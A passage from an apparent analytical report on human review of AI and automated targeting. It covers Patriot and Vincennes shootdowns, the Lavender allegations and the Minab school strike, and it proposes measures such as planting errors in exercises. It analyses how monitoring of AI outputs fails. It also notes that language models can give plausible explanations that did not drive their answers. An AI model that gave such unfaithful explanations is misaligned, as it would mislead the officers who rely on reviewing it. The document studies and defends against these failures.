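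One plausible explanation is that somebody went back to the manifest, which would have been an independent check because the chatbot had interpreted the manifest but had not written it. Another is that somebody recognised the style of AI writing and became suspicious, which would be a much less dependable safeguard. With so little known, the episode is evidence that a late review can work, but not that the American military has a procedure that would work again. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that intelligence experts told CNN the United States has no single standard for verifying what such tools produce.

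Cases like this also become known partly because somebody noticed the mistake. Any false reports that led to decisions nobody questioned would not appear in the news, so one success does not show what proportion of false reports reviewers catch.

Keating describes the episode as a textbook case of automation bias. That may fit the analyst, who had intelligence about the manifest and could have compared it with the chatbot's answer. It fits the commanders less well. If they saw only the finished report, they had no contradicting evidence to ignore and may not have known a machine was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

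### What a confidence score can tell a reviewer

A confidence score is a program's own estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. Accurate scores would help a reviewer decide where to look. Suppose 500 nominations score 99 per cent and another 500 score 81 per cent. If the scores are accurate, the first group contains about 5 errors and the second about 95. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each nomination in the second group needs about 83 hours and examines about 95 of the 100 errors.

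Inaccurate scores lead reviewers to put that effort in the wrong place. The experimental American Air Force program described earlier reported 90 per cent confidence but was right only about 25 per cent of the time. In 100 labels with that score, a reviewer would expect 10 mistakes, but there would be about 75. A rule that required long reviews only for scores below 80 per cent would have exempted all of those mistakes.

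An approver usually can't tell from a confidence score whether it is accurate. Someone has to collect many outputs with the same score, find out how many were correct, and repeat this when conditions change. Even then, the score is not an independent check on the output, because the same program produces both. Whatever causes the program to label irrigation pipes as launch tubes can also cause it to give that label a high score.

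A score also applies only to the classification the program makes. An image recogniser could correctly label a picture as a two-storey building with 99 per cent confidence without assessing whether soldiers or children use the building. If the display shows one number beside the word "target", an officer may mistake it for the probability that the strike is lawful.

### What a source link can reveal

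A source link lets the reviewer open the material behind a claim, which is most useful when the machine has misread that material. If the report on the Chinese ship had linked its claim about nuclear components to the relevant line of the manifest, a reader could have compared the two in about a minute.

Links can also show a reviewer that documents which agree share a single source. A nomination might cite an imagery note, a planning document and a threat summary that all describe a site as an IRGC facility. If she follows the links and finds that all three took the description from one database entry, she has one source, whereas she would have two if the imagery note rested on a photograph taken last week. The dates matter as much as the number of documents, since an entry can be correct when written and wrong ten years later.

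A link would have helped less with the outdated entry in Minab. It would have led to a database that described the site as military, so the claim would have matched its source. The analyst's contrary remark was in another system, and a list of the sources behind a nomination does not normally include information the software never received. To find such information, a reviewer has to search for evidence against the target, for example by looking up the address on a public map. That search can take much longer than opening a link, and there may be nothing to find.

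### When explanations increase misplaced trust

An explanation gives reasons for a system's output, for example by highlighting part of a picture or adding a paragraph of text. An explanation helps if it directs the approver to something she can judge for herself. If software labels a truck a launcher and highlights the long tubes on its back, she can zoom in and may see that they are irrigation pipes.

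Explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of book and beer reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The participants were not officers and the stakes were low, but the result shows why greater acceptance is a poor measure of a good explanation. The same doubt applies to the Israeli targeting experiment, in which more detail made personnel more willing to approve the software's targets.

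Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found a more favourable result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard to solve but the AI's highlighted path was easy to check, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easy enough.

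The two results are compatible. A maze path that runs through a wall is visibly wrong, but a fluent argument about a law-school question can be wrong without any obvious flaw, and checking it may take as much work as answering the question without help. Target review involves both kinds of problem. Checking a highlighted object in a clear video is like checking the maze path. A written argument that a man's travel and phone calls make him a fighter is closer to the law-school question, and an officer under time pressure is likely to read it without testing it.

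Approvers need to be especially careful with explanations written by language models, because a model can give a convincing reason that did not determine its answer. According to Military Times, Maven uses such a model to draft legal justifications for strikes. A draft can save a legal adviser time, but if the model works from an outdated database entry, the adviser starts from a draft that repeats the error in legal language.

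An explanation can accurately report the software's reasons and still rest on a false premise. If software had explained a nomination of the Minab school, the stated reasons might have been that the building stood in an IRGC compound, beside a naval installation. A reviewer who checked those reasons against the database would have found that they matched, because the error was in the database itself.

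## How orders, incentives and blame shape approval

An officer with enough time, good information and a realistic view of the software can still approve a wrong nomination because her organisation expects her to approve. For example, the organisation may set a machine to fire by default, demand more targets, or punish delay more harshly than error.

Suppose an operator must decide whether to fire at an approaching aircraft. After all her checks, she puts the probability that it is hostile at *p*. Firing at a friendly aircraft would cost her *F*, and waiting while an enemy attacks would cost her *W*. Firing then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *W*. Firing costs her less if

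*p* > *F* / (*F* + *W*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad for her, she should fire when *p* is above 50 per cent. If mistakenly waiting is nine times as bad for her as mistakenly firing, she should fire when *p* is above 10 per cent.

Now suppose the software reports an enemy, and such reports are right nine times in ten. She checks, notices that the aircraft is climbing like an airliner, and lowers her estimate from 90 to 30 per cent. She holds fire if her threshold is 50 per cent, but if it is 10 per cent she fires, and her check has made no difference. Her approval is then a rubber stamp with respect to that error, although she was attentive and did not overtrust the software.

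A low threshold for approving fire against an incoming missile can be justified, because a missile that gets through may kill the operator and the troops she is protecting. The organisation adds to the pressure to approve if it blames her for not firing. Waiting usually risks much less harm when the target is a man asleep at home, so a low threshold for such strikes is harder to defend as a necessity.

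One can separate an operator's over-trust from the effects of policy by imagining a colleague in the operator's place who trusts the machine exactly as much as it deserves. If the colleague would probably have prevented the mistake, over-trust was an important cause. If she would also have approved the attack, her orders, equipment or incentives explain the mistake.

### The Tornado and the F-18

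In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings, reports that the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for it. The operators sent the aircraft an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, got no reply, and fired.

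The board found several reasons for the mistake. The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave its crew no warning. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have those codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

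According to the board, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. That estimate is probably better than ARI's figure of less than ten seconds, which makes the task look almost impossible, because the board had access to witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder. The crew had time to wait a little, and the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had. But the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in identifying false alarms.

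US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules themselves as a contributory factor. Over-trust probably mattered too, since an operator with better-calibrated trust might have waited, but the Army had trained the crew to trust the system and its rules allowed them to act on that trust.

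The second shootdown, set off when a tactical director ordered launchers from standby back to ready, killed the pilot of an American F-18. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) explains that the missile the crew thought they were facing was a false radar track produced by electromagnetic interference. At the end of its flight, the Patriot interceptor used its own seeker to look for a missile and found the F-18.

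The director did not mean to fire, so trusting the radar less would not necessarily have saved the pilot. Commanders had introduced the standby step to get a second look at each target, but they left the batteries in automatic mode, so the effect of the director's order depended on that setting.

### How automatic became the default

Hawley worked on Patriot at intervals for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of the human causes of the shootdowns. He traces the shootdowns to decisions the Army made long before the crews went on duty.

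Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a commander might accept a high risk of hitting something else. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. Automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance was not to use this mode.

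That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley says the Army came home very confident in the system, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, automatic engagement was the default in official guidance.

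The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which would have been appropriate under heavy missile attack. But the board counted only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days of the 2003 war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

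American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, destroyed friendly aircraft. That was only about one mistake per 20,000 sorties. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead of nine and the number of false alarms had stayed the same, more than 99 per cent of the alarms would have been real. Whether it is reasonable or dangerous to tell crews to trust the alarm can therefore depend on how many missiles the enemy fires. The crews could not easily work out from a radar screen what share of alarms would be real, but the people who wrote the doctrine could have estimated it.

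Commanders also knew about some of the technical problems. The Defense Science Board wrote that the encrypted IFF system had performed badly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

After the war, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant during a shift he described as almost 24 hours of boredom and "one minute of panic". Hawley thinks this is unreasonable to ask of people. He found that training had focused on certifying crews for duty through rote drills, and that routine Army postings moved soldiers on before they became proficient. American policy has long required "positive human control" of such systems. In Hawley's experience, officials have sometimes accepted little more than "a warm body" at the controls as meeting this requirement.

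Accounts differ on how much automatic mode contributed to the incidents. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of them Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, which fits the British description of the Tornado case. But Hawley also argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. If the crew confirms whatever appears on the screen, semi-automatic mode adds little more than a button press.

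Hawley has a stake in this account, because he warned the Army in 1992 about the course it was taking and the shootdowns seemed to prove him right. However, the British board and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training to trust the system, and their findings do not depend on his reputation. Those findings are good evidence that over-trust was partly an Army policy.

After the F-18 incident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. Crews had fired too readily under the old rule and might not be able to fire at all under the new one, and both rules left very little to the operator's judgement.

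### What Aegis displayed in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Nothing in the official record supports the claim by Kahn and colleagues, repeated above in the discussion of algorithm aversion, that the ship's Aegis system identified the plane as an airliner.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). In his endorsement, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the ship's Aegis combat system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", so people had to do that. The claim that Aegis identified an airliner may come from the investigators' conclusion, after studying the ship's data tapes, that the flight had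 followed a normal commercial profile.

| | What the ship's recorded data show | What members of the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A continuous climb, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | A descent towards the ship, reported shortly before the order to fire |
| IFF signal | Mode III, code 6760, throughout the flight | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
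| Type of aircraft | None given | An F-14 |

The Mode II signal was probably real but came from another aircraft. An operator had aimed the ship's IFF query at Bandar Abbas airfield, which served civilian and military flights, and did not move it as the airliner flew away. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* also describes a mistaken match between the signal and the aircraft taking off. The reading appeared at least once early in the flight, but the main radar system never registered it.

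The Mode III signal was correct, but it did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. The altitude data should have been more useful. The sailor who kept reporting a descent had a display that showed the aircraft climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air defence had the same information on the console in front of him, but passed on the sailor's reports without looking at it. He told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them."

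Navy medical experts suggested that the sailor's mind had rejected data that did not fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The crew disregarded correct machine data, but this is a weak example of algorithm aversion because nobody seems to have considered the altitude reading and decided to distrust it. The crew gave too much weight to one machine reading, overlooked another, and believed a colleague.

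### An enemy by default

The crew's mistakes may have mattered less than a standing order. The task force in the Gulf had told its ships to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe thought that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been a suspected enemy and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, approved most of the investigation's findings but had the order corrected.

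The default required the aircraft to show that it was harmless, and the ship's crew had few ways to check. The ship broadcast five warnings on a military frequency, where the Navy's own briefing said commercial aircraft would not answer. It broadcast four more on the civilian emergency frequency, but the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. Silence was therefore only weak evidence of hostility. American ships in the Gulf also had little recent practice with airliners. In the month before the shootdown, they issued 150 challenges to aircraft, of which 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial flights.

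A superior's approval did not add a real check when the Vincennes misidentified an aircraft. Its crew told the task force that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that they intended to fire at 20 nautical miles. The task force agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. But the command ship's data link was not working, and its staff had not plotted commercial routes on the charts in the command room. They had no independent evidence of what the aircraft was, so they could only rubber-stamp the crew's identification.

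Crist concluded that a change in how the crew was organised had also removed a second check on the information coming from the ship's air-defence team. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time, so he had placed his best air-defence officer beside him and relied on that officer's summaries. This left a less experienced officer in charge of the team at the air-defence consoles. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time.

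It is unclear whether a better-calibrated officer would have prevented the attack. Crowe thought the altitude alone was unlikely to have settled the matter, given the other uncertainties and the short time left. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The captain's behaviour gives Crist's view some support. He had let the aircraft come closer than 20 miles without firing, against advice, because he had no sign of its radar. This suggests he was still looking for contrary evidence and might have held fire a little longer if someone had told him the aircraft was climbing.

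The captain of the USS Vincennes was under pressure from policy and recent experience. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy reprimanded the Stark's captain, who had failed to defend his ship. New rules then emphasised that commanders did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. According to the US Department of Defense, after the Vincennes shot down an airliner, Crowe found no culpable conduct on board, and the Defense Secretary ordered the withdrawal of the one administrative censure mentioned in his memorandum to Central Command. The Los Angeles Times reported the outcome under the headline *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

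Another captain could easily have concluded from comparing the two captains that the Navy cared more about delay than about error, although they faced different evidence and the comparison does not prove it. In the formula above, he would have assigned a high value to *W* and a lower one to *F*, and so fired at a lower probability.

### Lavender and the accepted error rate

The best-known allegations about rubber-stamping come from Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham published *Lavender* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

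According to the article, officers checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that Lavender was correct about 90 per cent of the time. Commanders then allowed staff to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Staff still checked mainly that the target was a man, because the armed groups have few or no women in their military wings.

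If this account is accurate, reviewers could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but they would approve a civilian man as readily as a fighter if his phone or movements resembled a fighter's. Their approval was therefore a rubber stamp for what was probably the more common kind of error.

The officers knew that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten, and they approved its targets anyway because their commanders had accepted that rate, so they did not necessarily trust it too much. An officer whose trust matched the system's accuracy perfectly would also have expected about one target in ten to be wrong. She could have refused to take part, but knowing more about the software would not have given her a reason or the means to stop a particular strike. Of the cases here, this one best fits the explanation that policy from above shapes approval.

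An accepted error rate can also change as demand for targets rises. Abraham's sources said that superiors pressed them for more targets, and that on days with too few, they lowered the score needed to mark a person as a target. The table illustrates the effect with made-up figures.

| Minimum score | People marked | Wrongly marked | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
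| Low | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% |

Lowering the minimum score from medium to low adds 2,000 people to the list, of whom 800, or 40 per cent, are wrongly marked. The error rate for the whole list is 25 per cent. A commander who remembers that the program was "90 per cent accurate" in an earlier sample may not notice the change, because the software is the same. Nor does that figure show that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of 37,000 people, because the sample may have used a different minimum score and the result also depends on whom the officers counted as a militant.

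The Israeli military denies the central claims. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial and the testimony conflict on what the software did, but both could be partly right about the review process if the rules required an independent examination and some units skipped it under pressure.

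Kahn and colleagues attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted, which they equate with the rules of engagement, rather than to reviews lasting seconds. They make this point in a footnote, citing a 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, and do not examine the controversy in detail. The evidence for 20-second reviews is not much stronger, since it comes from one anonymous officer describing his own work, and other units may have behaved differently.

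The dispute over seconds matters less than it seems to, because even a careful reviewer has to apply the rules for approving strikes. Suppose every review took ten minutes, but the rules allowed a strike whenever a man was judged at least 80 per cent likely to be a fighter. If those estimates were accurate, a reviewer who followed the rules would approve killing a civilian in up to one case in five. Longer reviews would help only if they turned up information that lowered a target's estimate below the threshold. Abraham's sources also reported that commanders permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. If they did, a reviewer could identify every target correctly and still have little power to prevent civilian deaths.

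### The moral crumple zone

When such a system fails, the person who gave the last approval is easy to identify. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. She compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

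The F-18 shootdown is a good example of this. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. The crew had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubted that they ever knew for certain they had fired at an F-18. The director was the person closest to the mistake, but he had not designed the automatic mode, shortened the training or created the false track.

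The Vincennes is a less clear example. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis until leaks from the investigation blamed its operators. That resembles a crumple zone, since blaming the crew protected the machine. But the crew had misreported the altitude, and the officer beside the captain could have checked it by looking down. Elish's idea applies to people with little control, and this officer had some. The Pentagon also eventually cleared the crew, and Crowe assigned principal responsibility to Iran.

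In the Tornado case, nobody near the decision took much blame. Central Command did not fault the crew for firing because they had followed the rules. This was probably fair to the individuals, but it left unanswered who should have written better rules, even though the mistake had killed two people.

Operators can learn from such outcomes how to protect themselves. The table shows the incentives of an officer who reviews targets for an organisation that wants more targets.

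| | The target is real | The target is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| She approves | Credit for a successful strike | Blame only if somebody investigates, and the rules may excuse her |
| She refuses | Blame for a missed target | Little credit, since nobody may learn that she was right |

Approval is the safer choice for her in both columns unless investigations are common or the rules are strict. Threatening operators with heavier punishment would give them more reason to avoid a wrong approval, but it would not give them better information. It could also make them refuse sound nominations or collect paperwork to defend themselves. For instance, blaming the last officer to approve the strike on the school in Minab would not have corrected the outdated database.

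### How practice lowers the standard

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that air defence has gradually changed what people regard as adequate human control. Their *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) examines 28 air-defence systems with automated or autonomous features, along with several shootdowns, including those by Patriot and the Vincennes. They say operators need to understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the machine's output. In their view, air-defence operators often cannot do these things, and though they remain in the process, their role has little effect.

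The standard for human control fell without any government announcing it. Militaries made missiles faster, then automated the response, then trained crews to supervise the automation, and each step was a sensible reaction to the previous one. Under the resulting standard, the operator in the control station is what Hawley calls a "warm body". Because other states rarely objected, the practice came to look normal, and diplomats could then cite decades of air defence as proof that weapons with autonomous functions are already under human control.

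The argument has two weaknesses. Shootdowns show how control fails but not how often crews prevent a mistake, because a decision not to fire attracts little attention. People also shot down friendly aircraft long before they had computers to help them, so it is hard to say how far the standard fell without knowing how well earlier crews did.

Practice can also shift toward more human oversight. After 2003, the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement. According to Hawley, the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right, added oversight of engagements and taught crews to question its classifications. But he says similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests when events departed from the script.

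A rough comparison of the Army and Navy shows how policy can affect the use of similar technology. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy preferred human decisions for Aegis. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track. Its 1991 training manual told them that IFF equipment might not be working properly, and that they should assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF response.

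The difference between the services suggests that the equipment does not make over-reliance on automation inevitable. But the accidents were few and happened in different wars, and the Navy's manual was written after the Vincennes accident, so there is too little evidence to tell which policy is safer. A preference for human judgement also does not guarantee a correct decision. A sailor who followed the Navy's instruction could be sceptical of the machine and still have to treat an airliner with a broken transponder as an enemy.

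## How to keep human review effective

An armed force that wants its reviewers to catch wrong nominations must first measure how many they catch now. The override rate, the share of nominations that a reviewer rejects, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor measure of this. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 nominations, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Reviewer who finds the errors | Reviewer who rejects at random |
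|---|---|---|
| Nominations rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong nominations caught, on average | 20 | 0.4 |
| Wrong nominations approved, on average | 0 | 19.6 |

The second reviewer rejects each nomination with a probability of 2 per cent, so of the 20 wrong nominations, she rejects an average of 0.4 (20 × 0.02). A headquarters that looked only at override rates would consider the two reviewers equally sceptical. It would also need to know which nominations were wrong to tell them apart.

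Researchers can test how well reviewers spot errors by planting some. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They also revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of instances when the AI was wrong and 17 per cent when it was right, so counting only revisions would have shown very little about how well they spotted errors.

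If target reviewers did equally well, they would catch about 9 of the 20 wrong nominations but also reject 98 of the 980 correct ones, so fewer than one in ten of their rejections would be justified. Their review could still be useful, because a second team could re-examine all 107 rejected nominations in about 18 hours at ten minutes each.

### Planting errors in an exercise

In an exercise, the organisers know what every target is and nobody fires at a real village. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for checking AI judgement in science, based on a case from organic chemistry. Adapted to target review, which is a use nobody seems to have tested, it might go like this:

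1. Choose a site that the organisers have visited, and keep a correct file on it.
2. Make a second version of the file with a single error, such as an old database entry that calls a school a barracks.
3. Give some reviewers the correct file and others the wrong one, to measure how often they approve each.
4. Give half of each group ordinary instructions, and warn the other half that the file may contain an error.
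5. Record which sources each reviewer opened and how long the review took.

The fourth step helps identify the cause of a failure. Reviewers who find the error only after a warning can see it but do not normally look for it. If reviewers miss the error even after a warning, the file may lack the necessary evidence, or they may not know how to read it.

A fair test needs many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, her observed catch rate is 60 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. If she catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53 to 67 per cent. A whole staff's catch rate is therefore easier to measure than one officer's, because the staff together reviews more planted errors.

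Planted errors can also make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are, according to research cited in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on how much time AI saves after accounting for review. The paper also notes that in visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare. If half the files in an exercise are wrong, reviewers will soon expect errors. Keeping the share at a realistic 2 per cent would avoid this, but 50 planted errors would then require 2,500 files, or about 417 hours of reviewing at ten minutes per file.

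Planting errors in live operations is dangerous because false nominations have to look real, so reviewers will approve some of them. If a headquarters planted ten a day and its reviewers caught 60 per cent, a technical block would have to stop four approved strikes on the wrong place every day. The standby step on Patriot was also meant to prevent an unwanted launch, but it failed because of one misunderstood order. False data can spread into other records, where it may influence a different strike months later. Reviewers who know about the tests may also start to mistake real warning signs for part of a test.

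Two safer methods are to replay old nominations on a network with no connection to any weapon, and to have a second team re-check a random sample of approved targets using fresh pictures before the strike. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which covers human oversight of AI in civilian life, similarly recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which people agreed with the machine. Random samples are good for estimating how many errors get through, but poor for measuring how many the reviewers caught. If 2 per cent of nominations are wrong, a sample of 100 contains only about two errors.

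Staff can also learn from past strikes. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. Checking requires records. War on the Rocks describes how, after a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators could not do this for a target that software had nominated in an untraceable way.

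### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the machine's advice has something to compare it with. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this among the known remedies, and *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes document-review software that requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before it shows them the AI's next to theirs, with the differences marked.

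The best measurement of the effect of judging first comes from the laboratory puzzles about medicines for aliens. People under time pressure followed less of the poor advice if they answered before seeing it, but they took about a third more time and still followed nearly half of it. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, which also supports the reasoning behind judging first. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people overseeing an AI that was usually right, also stresses how hard it is to give useful help to people who can see the AI's output.

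In target review, it is difficult to have people judge before they see the machine's advice, because the nomination is itself the advice. An officer who finds a picture of a farmhouse in her approval queue already knows that it has been nominated as a target. The headquarters could mix nominated sites with ordinary ones and ask an analyst to describe each building before she learns which ones were nominated. With one ordinary site for every nominated one, she would have twice as many pictures to look at. She might also cling to a wrong first answer, as many of the West Point participants seem to have done when the advice was correct.

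### Telling reviewers how the software fails

Training reviewers on the specific errors of the version in service would be more useful than warning them that AI makes mistakes, because they would learn where to look. They might learn, for example, that the system confuses irrigation pipes with launch tubes and is ten times worse in haze. This knowledge changes how much reviewers check as well as what they check.

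*Counting the Bandages* measured how a stated error rate affects checking. The researchers planted wrong figures in briefs that an AI had drafted for a client. The actual share of defective drafts was 30 per cent.

| Error rate given in the instructions | Reviews that looked nothing up | Briefs that reached the client with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3% (false) | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |

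Across all versions of the experiment, the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure in 20 reviews, and corrected the figure in all 20. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews in which the reviewer had not looked at such a line. In this task, at least, the difficulty was getting reviewers to check. But this was office work with a high error rate and easily found evidence, and it is uncertain whether officers choosing targets would respond as sharply to a number.

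Military evidence for such training is thin. Nobody has shown that training explains the West Point cadets' better results, and retrained Patriot crews still made similar mistakes in tests. Any improvement may also wear off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to the recommendations of a risk-assessment tool and then drifted back to their earlier habits. A headquarters that tested its reviewers only in the week after a course could easily overestimate its lasting effect.

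The number of people to train is growing quickly. A senior Pentagon official told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Training 50,000 new users for one day each would take more than 200 working years in total, and some of the training would be out of date after the next major update. Most users probably never approve a strike, so the Pentagon could start with the far smaller number who do.

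### Showing doubt and the age of the data

The Pentagon's systems already displayed the age of each record, but this did not prevent the strike that hit a school in Minab. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that, according to two of CNN's sources, senior commanders disregarded warnings about outdated records for "expediency".

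There may have been too many warnings for commanders to act on. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the intelligence behind the first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and had not finished the rest when the strikes began. If 600 of 1,000 records carry the same warning, the warning cannot help a commander tell a school from a barracks. Updating mobile targets first makes military sense because they move, but outdated records of fixed sites may put civilians at greater risk, since ten years is long enough for a military building to become a school.

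A stronger remedy would be to give each record an expiry date, after which the software would not forward it for approval until someone renewed it or a named commander signed an exemption. If renewal took 30 minutes per target, 1,000 targets would require 500 person-hours, or 63 people working for one eight-hour day. That is feasible for a campaign that staff have planned for months. A commander in a hurry might sign one exemption for the whole list, so the rule should require a separate signature for each target.

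Software can also show a range instead of a single score, for instance that a truck is between 60 and 90 per cent likely to be a launcher. The range makes doubt harder to overlook, but it will mislead reviewers if it misstates the software's uncertainty. No one has reliably measured how such ranges affect target reviewers.

Removing a misleading label may sometimes work better than warning people about it. *Counting the Bandages* cites a 2026 experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues on language models that review computer code. The models recovered their ability to find faults when the researchers removed misleading information about the code, but not when the researchers only warned them about it. People may react differently. This would be easy to test in an exercise by hiding the words "IRGC facility" from half of the imagery analysts until they had described the building.

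### Checks that draw on other information

Easily found independent sources might have exposed the error in Minab. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that even Iranian business listings included the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person.

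The timing of such a check matters a great deal. Albergotti's sources say that the military already had software that compares satellite pictures for changes, but that it normally examined a planned target only after a human reviewer had noticed something odd. Suppose the reviewer notices half of the changed sites, and the software recognises nine in ten. Running the software only after the reviewer notices something would then catch at most half of the changed sites, while running it on every target would catch nine in ten.

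- If the software runs only after the reviewer raises a doubt, and the target stays on the list unless the software confirms it, the two together catch 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent.
- If the software runs on every target, and either of them can stop the strike, they catch 1 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 95 per cent, provided that their misses are independent.

In the first arrangement, the review is slightly worse with the software than with the reviewer alone. In the second, false alarms add work. If the software wrongly reports a change at one in ten of 980 valid targets, someone has to look at 98 more files. Public maps also contain mistakes, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a conflict between sources is a reason to look again before striking, not proof that the site is civilian.

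### Review times and caps

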